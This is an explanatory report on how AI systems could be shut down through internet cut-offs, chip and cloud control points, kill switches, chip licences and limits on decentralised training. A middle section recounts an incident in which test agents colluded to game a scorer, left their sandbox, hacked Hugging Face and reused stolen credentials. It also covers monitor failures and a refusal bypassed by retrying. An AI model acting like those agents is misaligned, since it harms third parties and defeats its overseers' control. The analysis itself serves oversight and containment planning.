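Iran designed its network so that it could be disconnected. International traffic passes through a few state-controlled gateways, so officials can cut the country off without asking each provider to withdraw its routes. They did this on 16 November 2019 during widespread protests. According to The Wire's *How Iran turned off the internet*, the government announced after five days that it would gradually restore access. Many domestic services, including banks and government websites, kept working because Iran had spent years moving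 them onto a national network. Another blackout began during protests on 8 January 2026 and lasted for weeks. Some Iranians got around it with smuggled satellite terminals.

These cases show that a determined government can shut off most of one country's internet access for days or weeks. The shutdowns worked because the government had authority over the few companies that controlled access, and the people it was trying to stop had no alternative ready. Neither condition holds for a rogue AI on the global internet. Iran's domestic network also suggests that copies of an AI on either side of a closed border could still communicate with others on the same side.

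A national cut-off might be more useful as a quarantine for a country that the AI had not yet reached. If the system again doubled its copies every day and placed them at random, a country with 1% of the world's suitable computers would have a 72% chance of containing no copies after five days, a 28% chance after a week and almost no chance after ten days. A government could gain a lot from cutting its connections in the first few days, but it would then have the least evidence that a cut-off was necessary.

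RAND's rehearsal of an AI emergency suggests that officials would find it hard to decide so quickly. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI for the attack, and that some of those responses were incompatible. Many also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. Vermeer suggests that governments could do better by agreeing on plans before a crisis, so that each could act quickly on the systems within its reach.

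## How far chips, data centres and hosted services can serve as control points

A government would have to deal with only five companies, all American, to reach most of the world's AI computing power, compared with thousands of networks to shut down the internet. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

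Chip production is even more concentrated. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the AI chips that Nvidia, Google and others design. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI, who listed the requirements for an international halt, put the number of highly advanced chip factories in the dozens. They note that satellite images and electricity use could confirm that a factory had closed.

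Closing the chip factories would soon limit the computing power available for AI, though it would not stop any system already running. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, or about 3.2 times a year. At that rate, a year without new chips would leave the world with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

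The best-known AI developers own few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its own from Amazon and Google. A government could therefore send an order to the developer, which knows what its model is doing, or to the owner of the chips, which can turn them off even if the developer refuses. If each route independently had a 90% chance of working, there would be a 99% chance that at least one worked.

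Turning off everything the five companies own would be a crude way to stop one developer. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the leading developers together probably used less than half. The rest is used for other work, such as choosing which advertisements and videos people see. If a government shut down the five companies' 71% to stop OpenAI, OpenAI would lose at most about a fifth of that computing power. This would be much more precise than shutting down the internet, but it would still do most of its damage to other users. Having each cloud company cut off only the developer would make far more sense.

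The remaining 29% is also too large to ignore. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Smaller buyers account for the rest. Some of those buyers are Chinese companies that an American order would not reach. Epoch's ownership figures also leave out chips smuggled into China.

The largest sites are easy to find. In July 2026 Epoch AI described New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the biggest known AI data centre. It had a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and as much computing power as 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In September, Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. But Epoch's list of large data centres covers less than half of the world's AI computing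 power.

A few large owners are good control points for stopping a training run or ending the mass use of a service, but controlling them can't rule out a few copies of a model running elsewhere. Training a leading model usually takes a very large site, but running one copy takes far fewer chips. If a copy needed 16 H100s, New Carlisle could run nearly 44,000 copies, and somebody with a thousandth of its chips could run 43.

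### Shutting down a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can stop it in five steps, each of which deals with something that the earlier ones leave behind.

| Step | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | Further output from the model | Programs that the model has already started |
| Revoke credentials | Access to other systems through known keys and accounts | Keys and accounts that nobody has found |
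| End running jobs | Agents and their programs on the provider's machines | Programs on other people's machines |
| Cut computing power | Everything on the affected chips | Copies elsewhere, and the stored weights |
| Secure the stored weights | New copies made from the provider's files | Copies that somebody has already taken |

An ordinary fault may need only the first step. The later steps matter when an agent has been active in other computer systems, because its programs can keep running without it. Securing the weights does not mean deleting them. Investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong, and H.R. 9917 would require a company to preserve it.

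These steps are simplest when one company runs every copy. But according to Epoch, the large cloud companies all offer models from other developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, through their own services. Stopping one popular model could therefore require action from its developer and three cloud companies, each with data centres in several countries.

The number of parties affects how long a shutdown takes, because it is complete only when the slowest has finished. Suppose all $n$ parties receive the order at once and take an average time $m$ to carry it out. If their times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times, the last will finish after an average of

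$$m\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right).$$

If four parties worked at the same time and took an average of one hour each, it would take about 2.1 hours for all of them to finish. If each party had separate teams in five countries, it would take about 3.6 hours for all 20 teams to finish. If officials instead contacted the teams one at a time and waited for each to finish, the process would take 20 hours. A list of emergency contacts could therefore save more time than a faster switch.

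The formula assumes that everybody obeys. An American cloud company can usually control its foreign data centres from the United States, so a shutdown needs fewer teams. But if a country's hospitals use the service, its government might tell the company's local staff to keep it running, and the shutdown would then have to wait for diplomatic negotiations.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI controlled the models and the test they were taking, so it could have stopped them at any time without the cooperation of several cloud companies or a foreign government. However, it did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

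The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used a shared message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

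OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, and its decision to restart testing mattered as much as its earlier decision not to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

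Training may also have encouraged the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some models had received rewards in training after using unintended methods to finish their tasks. Stopping the models during training could have prevented more harm than stopping them in July, but only if somebody had recognised the pattern.

Hugging Face acted before it knew who was attacking. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked stolen credentials. It first tried to analyse the attack with hosted AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. The restrictions on hosted models had hindered the victim of an attack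 by OpenAI's agents, which were running without the usual safeguards.

OpenAI read the disclosure and asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, where its staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had taken. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

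Once OpenAI understood this, it acted quickly but still needed more than a week to find everything. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff ended six groups of programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also prevented anyone from running ExploitGym and cut the research machines' outgoing connections. By 23 July, teams had reported that all work involving the model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference for the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more saved version, which had been little used.

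This is the clearest evidence so far of how hard it is to find copies of a model. OpenAI was searching its own systems with its own records, and nobody was trying to hide the extra version, but it still took six days to find. A government searching several companies would probably do worse. Stopping the first model would also not have prevented what happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had abandoned and used them to regain administrator access.

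No outside reviewer has published an assessment of how well OpenAI contained the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, before containment began. Their agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned improvements. The account of the shutdown therefore comes from OpenAI itself, although it includes enough embarrassing details to be fairly credible.

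### Thirty minutes to decide and 35 seconds to stop

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, the on-call team could let the run continue because nobody had shown that stopping it was necessary. The new rule is a large improvement, though it would have helped in June only if OpenAI had classed that alert as one of the most severe.

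OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring software finding something suspicious. Together, the two limits allow about an hour between detection and a pause. In July, the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from controlling one program on Hugging Face's machines to having administrator access in several parts of its network, so a pause after an hour would have ended the attack near its beginning.

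The 30-minute rule only helps if staff answer the alert, so OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically when nobody responds. The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems, which would remove the delay but also remove the person who might notice a mistake.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out the decision. Its Control Room gives each research job an identification number. Whenever a job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks that number with Control Room and refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as saying that stopping a job takes at most 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests.

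Control Room carries out only the first of the five steps. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the job's own code keeps running after the model stops answering, so staff still have to end the job and revoke any credentials it holds. Model output also stops if Control Room fails. This is safer in an emergency, but a fault in one service can then halt all the research that depends on it.

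The system covers OpenAI's research, where the July incident happened. Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds* reports that OpenAI considers its customer-facing service already more centralised and quick to shut down. OpenAI has not published a comparable time limit for that service.

Even a perfect version of Control Room would have made little difference in July without better detection. OpenAI took nine days to recognise the attack, more than 22,000 times as long as 35 seconds. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved this monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so it may work less well against a different attack.

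Anthropic's results are also a reason for caution. The company tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. With an independent one-in-three chance of detection in each trial, fewer than 2% of the attacks would have escaped all ten. The failures clearly weren't independent, so running the same monitor again is a poor substitute for a different kind of check.

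### Chip operating licences

Control Room works only if the agents cannot tamper with the machines that enforce it. This is a practical concern, because on 19 July OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, had warned in September 2025 that safety software assumes the hardware is secure and that people can switch it off, as reported in TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. He wanted real-time kill switches built into AI clusters, a very different position from Nvidia's.

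A chip operating licence would go further by giving an outside body control over the hardware. The Center for New American Security's *Secure, Governable Chips* made the best-known proposal in 2024. A basic version would work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected part of each chip, so that the chip can prove its identity.
2. The owner asks the licensing body for permission to use the chip.
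3. The body checks that the owner is following the rules, and signs a licence that is valid for that chip until a certain date.
4. The chip checks the signature and the date before it does any work.
5. If the licence expires without a replacement, the chip stops or runs much more slowly.

This resembles Control Room, except that the permission lasts for days or months instead of seconds. The length matters a great deal. Suppose licences last for a time $L$, expire evenly over that period, and can be renewed only when they expire. If the licensing body stops issuing them, the share of chips that have stopped after a time $t$ is

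$$\frac{t}{L}.$$

If the licensing body stopped renewing 30-day licences, only 3% of the chips would stop on the first day, and half would still be running after 15 days. With one-day licences, all of them would stop within a day. A fault that accidentally halted renewals for a day would shut down the same share of chips in each case. Longer licences suit enforcing export rules or a treaty, but a sudden emergency needs shorter ones, which carry a much greater risk of accidental shutdowns.

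Licences have other known weaknesses. The owner holds the chip and may have years to look for a way to alter it. A flaw in the protected part could affect every chip of the same design, and anyone who stole the licensing body's signing key could issue valid licences to anyone else. Buyers could also choose chips without the mechanism, so the Center wants countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate, Axios reports.

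In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the technical readiness of chip-level controls as low, meaning that important parts still lacked working prototypes. They rated data-centre controls as high, meaning that no technical obstacle remained. If the operator cooperates or police can enter the building, somebody can cut the power. A licence would be most useful where neither is possible, such as in a hostile country, but the owner would also have the most freedom to tamper with the chip there.

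### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are less ambitious than licences and closer to practical use. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the time $t$ that this takes. A signal in optical fibre travels at a speed $v$ of about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the distance $d$ to the chip must satisfy

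$$d\le\frac{vt}{2}.$$

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to reply to a server, it is within 1,000 kilometres of that server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

The check can show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. A slow connection makes a chip look more distant than it is, so a legitimate owner with poor internet service might fail the check. Using more landmark servers and repeating the measurements would reduce this problem. The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. A chip that passes every check may still do forbidden work for a customer who rents it from another country.

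Hardware-based location tracking made progress after Barnett and colleagues gave it a low rating. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that supports such tracking, reports that by May 2026 developers had demonstrated location checks based on signal delays on Nvidia's H100 chips. Such checks are much easier to demonstrate on cooperative machines than to make work against a smuggler who wants to defeat them.

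The US Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported AI chips. Its main purpose is to keep the chips out of China, so it has support from people with little interest in kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that the checks would let the government approve more exports without making smuggling easier.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early draft of the bill, let companies choose among methods that included checks with a landmark server, on-site audits and regular certificates from an American company that controls the chips. An audit can reveal that chips are missing without any new hardware, but it may do so months after they disappeared.

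The bill gained momentum in March 2026, when prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0 and lists Ted Lieu, who sponsored H.R. 9917, as a cosponsor. By mid-July, the Senate was expected to add the Chip Security Act to its annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks.

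The Senate version of the Chip Security Act, as summarised by PolicyRisk, would require location checks on chips within 180 days. Officials would also have a year from enactment to study further measures, including tamper protection and ways to verify what work a chip is doing, and could make them compulsory within another two years. None of these measures would let the government turn a chip off.

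The law would still help officials work out where a dangerous system could run, by giving them better records of advanced chips abroad. But its rules apply to exports, so they would not create a register of chips inside the United States, where New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are located.

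## AI that runs outside those control points

A good gaming computer can run a capable AI model without a cloud account or an export licence. An order to the large chip owners and AI developers would stop most AI use today, but it would miss the copies that people keep on their own machines. How much those copies matter depends on how good they are and how many can run at once. Such an order would miss more if people learned to train strong models without large data centres.

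### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Downloading an open-weight model means copying large files. The copy works without any further contact with the developer, who can take down the original page but can't delete or change what people have already saved. Anyone with a copy can also pass it on. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but about a week later somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept sharing and modifying the model.

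*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. An open release permanently removes those options. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often train the refusals away. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by trying again a few times.

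The last chance to stop an open-weight model is therefore before its release. Chinese companies make most of the leading ones, so Beijing has more influence over whether they are released than Washington or London. By August 2026, the American government had not tried to use its influence. That month, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that a new White House framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities did not seem to cover open ones. Barnett and Scher, the MIRI researchers who want an international Off Switch, expect highly capable models to be released openly if governments carry on as they are.

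### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures the lag with an index that combines many tests into one score, and the average gap was 8 points. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later with a score of 158.2.

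The lag seems to be longer for hacking, which matters more to a kill switch than most other abilities. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks that require many steps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months.

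It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests open models have caught up somewhat. Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, though a one-month difference is probably too small to mean much. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make open models look closer than they are in practice. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could really do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable.

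The lag limits how long a shutdown can keep a dangerous ability from spreading. Suppose a hosted model gains such an ability in January, and the government has it shut down. If open models are four months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability in May, or in August if the lag is seven months. AISI regards this period as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get something similar. A shutdown that also took the model away from defenders would waste part of that time.

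The shutdown might lengthen the lag, because some open developers train their models on the outputs of closed ones and would lose that training data. But it would not stop developers who already know how to make the next improvement themselves.

### How much memory a copy needs

The size of a model's weights determines which machines can run it. If a model has $N$ parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and each is stored in $b$ bits, the weights take up

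$$\frac{N\,b}{8}$$

bytes. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. People who run models at home often round them to 4 bits, which makes the files four times smaller and usually costs only a little quality.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card |
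| 72 billion | 144 GB | 36 GB | Two consumer graphics cards |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with eight data-centre chips |

The best consumer graphics cards have 24 to 32 GB of memory, so a 30-billion-parameter model fits on one with room for the text it is working on. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from April 2026, is about this size. The strongest open models are much larger. Kimi K2.5, for instance, has about a trillion parameters and takes up 500 GB, so it would need a server with eight 80 GB chips. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which most individuals can't afford but a company, a university or a criminal group with some money easily can.

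Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best AI. If that still holds, a dangerous ability that appeared in a hosted model in January would reach home computers by the following January. An order to data centres could no longer remove it, and neither could an export rule that exempts gaming hardware.

### Owning a copy and running it at scale

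A person with one copy can do much less than a company with a data centre. A simple model has to read all of its weights from memory to write each token (a word or part of a word). A consumer graphics card that reads 1,000 GB a second can read 15 GB of weights about 67 times a second, so it produces at most about 67 tokens a second for one user. This is faster than anyone can read, but too slow to replace thousands of programmers or run a large campaign of simultaneous attacks.

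Running 10,000 servers, each with a trillion-parameter model, would take several billion dollars and, at about 10 kilowatts per server, roughly 100 megawatts of electricity. Such a site would be very difficult to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that governments can still intervene when open-weight models run at scale, because this takes specialised hardware that usually sits in large clusters and costs more than most people can afford. Many people also run open models on rented cloud machines, where an order to the cloud company could shut them down.

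This is more reassuring if the danger comes from millions of copies working at once than if a few copies are enough. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and an attacker could do the same without a data centre.

### Training a model over the internet

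People who run open-weight models today depend on companies that train the models in data centres. Decentralised training could end that dependence, but it is hard because the chips have to exchange so much information. During training, each chip calculates how the weights should change to fit some text a little better, then shares those changes with the other chips. Chips in a data centre do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

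Home internet connections are far too slow to train a large model if the computers must exchange data frequently. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters, trained over links that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and training needs about 235,000 of them, so it would take about 5,000 years.

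Developers get around this by communicating less often and sending less each time. The usual method has four steps:

1. Each participant receives a full copy of the model and a different share of the training text.
2. The participants train their copies separately for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each one compares its new weights with the old, and sends only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits. It saves what it left out and adds it to a later message.
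4. Everybody averages the changes, updates their copy and starts again.

The largest run of this kind that its developers knew of in March 2026 was Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe, its participants divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Every number they sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. Compared with sending all of them at 32 bits, this reduces the message by a factor of

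$$\frac{4096\times 32}{64\times(2+12)}\approx 146.$$

They also communicated only once every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged everything at every step. In the setup Lidin and colleagues measured, participants trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for about 70 seconds, so their chips were busy almost 95% of the time.

These shortcuts make training less efficient. Epoch AI notes that spreading a run from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting its computing power by a third. If the pattern continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as a run in one data centre, which would be expensive but not a technical barrier.

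The method also requires every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, instead divides the model into stages and gives each participant only one. Text passes through the stages in turn over the internet, and the system compresses the data sent between them about 100-fold. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report that 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The network processed text 63% as fast as a cluster of data-centre chips with the same computing power would have.

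### The distance from the frontier

A training run takes roughly $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens of training text. The table below compares four decentralised runs with Grok 4, xAI's leading model of July 2025, for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of $5\times10^{26}$ operations. INTELLECT-1 came from the start-up Prime Intellect, and Consilience came from Nous Research. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, published before Covenant-72B, called Consilience the largest distributed run ever.

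| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | How many times less than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6\times10^{22}$ | 8,300 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9\times10^{23}$ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | 1,000 |
| Agora's public run | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | $2.6\times10^{22}$ | 19,000 |

Epoch AI likewise estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier runs. The run that relied mostly on home hardware is the furthest behind. Covenant-72B did much better, partly because it was less open than it sounds. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which very few people own.

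Covenant-72B's performance was also modest. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in issue 449 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024.

Decentralised runs have been growing quickly, though. Epoch AI finds that the largest ones have used about 20 times more computing power each year since 2020, while the frontier has recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, a 1,000-fold gap would close in

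$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(20/5)}\approx 5$$

years. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, and doubts that the faster rate can last that long, because somebody has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would have needed 100 days at its peak to train a model of GPT-4's scale. The machines of the Bitcoin network are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for one very large AI data centre. From comparisons like these, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

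A kill switch could fail well before then, because a model doesn't have to be the best to be dangerous. Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index with about an eightieth of the estimated computing power. Kimi K2.5 still used 12 times as much as Covenant-72B. At 20-fold growth a year, decentralised developers would reach that amount in about ten months, though they would also need the data and skill that went into Kimi K2.5. They have little reason to try while anyone can download Kimi K2.5 for free. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised training would become especially important if the companies that now release weights stopped doing so.

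### Whether a peer-to-peer system could be stopped

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, though people often confuse the two. In distributed training, one organisation runs a single job across several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run of this kind across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A government could easily stop such a run by ordering the company in charge to shut it down at all twelve sites. In decentralised training, members of a community supply the computers and no central body coordinates them.

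Kryś and colleagues are worried about fully decentralised AI, which would run on a peer-to-peer network in which the participants organise everything among themselves. Newcomers wouldn't need anybody's approval, because other participants would check their work with cryptographic proofs. If a machine failed or the police seized it, the network would reorganise and accept a replacement. Kryś and colleagues argue that such a network might train a model, and perhaps also run it, with no obvious point where a government could intervene. It could therefore weaken the control that specialised hardware now gives governments over open models. Some developers of decentralised AI want this result, for the reasons Illia Polosukhin gives.

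Kryś and colleagues concede that nobody had built a fully decentralised training system by 2025, and the large runs of 2026 weren't fully decentralised either. In Covenant-72B, a program called a validator scored the work submitted and chose up to 20 participants to contribute to each round. Participants exchanged their changes to the model through storage accounts at Cloudflare. An order to Cloudflare, or to whoever ran the validator, could have interrupted the run, at least until the organisers found a substitute.

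Agora has an even clearer control point. A single service called the Authorizer decides which machines may join, and machines return to it during the run to renew their credentials. If it stopped, no new machines could join, and the existing ones would probably drop out as their credentials expired. Machines left about 15 times a day, so without replacements the run would have shrunk anyway. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds the complete weights. But Pluralis hosted the services that saved the model's progress, so an order to the company would have had a good chance of stopping the run.

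The Authorizer keeps out machines that are too slow, checks that newcomers haven't altered the software, and sends them to the stages that need help. A network without it would have to solve those problems some other way, and attackers who wanted to ruin the model could join more easily. There is therefore a trade-off between being hard to shut down and being able to train a good model, though nobody has shown that it is permanent.

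Running a large model this way would also be slow. If each token had to pass through seven home computers and each hop took 40 milliseconds, the model would produce fewer than four tokens a second, compared with 67 on a single card. The network could serve many people at once, but it would only suit users who can wait, including an AI agent with weeks to finish a task.

The same techniques create a more immediate problem by making it easier to hide a training run inside ordinary data centres. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could divide one run among several cloud companies, keeping each part below the size that regulators watch. INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could space the exchanges out further to disguise the pattern. Cloud companies would probably have to share information about their customers to detect a divided run.

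### Agents on home computers

Agent software can look more decentralised than it is. OpenClaw, a free agent program that became popular in early 2026, runs on its users' computers, where it can read files and send messages. But it often calls a hosted model, because hosted models are better than anything most home computers can run.

Suppose a million people each run such an agent, and 90% of the agents rely on three hosted models. A government could not reach the computers one by one, but it could stop 900,000 agents from making further decisions by sending orders to three companies.

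Fewer agents would stop if users could switch models. If a fifth of the 900,000 agents switched automatically to an open-weight model on the same computer, 280,000 in total would keep running. Most of these would be less capable, since a model that fits on a home computer is weaker. The dependence on hosted models helps anyone who wants to stop agents, but it exists because hosted models are better and more convenient, and it will weaken as small models improve.

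The companies would also have to decide whom to cut off. A provider can block an account if it knows which agent is causing trouble. If it doesn't, it may have to choose between leaving the agent alone and withdrawing the model from all users.

In controlled tests where AI systems copied themselves to other computers, those computers were usually poorly protected and the weights were accessible. An agent that relies on a hosted model would have to steal the weights first, but one built on an open-weight model could download them again.

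### Napster and its successors

Napster, a program for sharing music, attracted more than 26 million users in its busiest month. The songs stayed on users' own computers, but Napster's servers kept the index of who had what. Record companies sued in December 1999, and the service went offline in July 2001 because of the case. By August, according to the research firm Webnoize, people were downloading about 3 billion files a month through the four largest alternatives, compared with 2.8 billion through Napster at its peak.

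Two of those alternatives, Gnutella and FastTrack, had no central index, because users' computers passed search requests to one another. The record companies sued the firms that distributed the software, and later more than 30,000 users. The lawsuits shut down Grokster in 2005 and LimeWire in 2010, but file sharing continued, and it lost much of its appeal only when cheap legal services offered a more convenient alternative.

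An order to one company can stop a hosted AI model, just as it could stop Napster's index. Napster's users moved so quickly because good substitutes were ready, and open-weight models are ready now. But an open model is months behind the best closed one and may need an expensive server, whereas a copied song was as good as the original and played on any computer. Shutting down hosted AI would therefore drive many users to open models but leave them with less capable systems, at least for a while.

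### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus was a botnet, a network of infected computers under criminals' control. It contained between 500,000 and a million machines, and the FBI estimated that its operators had stolen more than $100 million. The machines passed commands among themselves, and each kept a list of others to contact. If they couldn't reach one another, they looked for their operators at 1,000 new internet addresses every week.

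Security researchers tried to take over the network in January 2013 and won control of nearly all of it. They had missed a small group of machines with a separate connection to the operators, who recovered the rest within about two weeks. In June 2014, police and companies from more than ten countries tried again. They sent the infected machines false contact lists that directed them to a server the investigators controlled, and used court orders to block the fallback addresses. In July the US Department of Justice reported that all or nearly all of the active machines had been cut off from the criminals, although the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31%. Criminals were already distributing a new version of the software, and the man accused of leading the group remained free in Russia.

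This is the best evidence that governments can stop a peer-to-peer system. All the machines ran the same software, which was vulnerable to false information, so the investigators didn't need to find a central server or clean every computer. A network of AI agents running the same software might have a similar flaw, and governments could look for one in widely used agent programs before an emergency.

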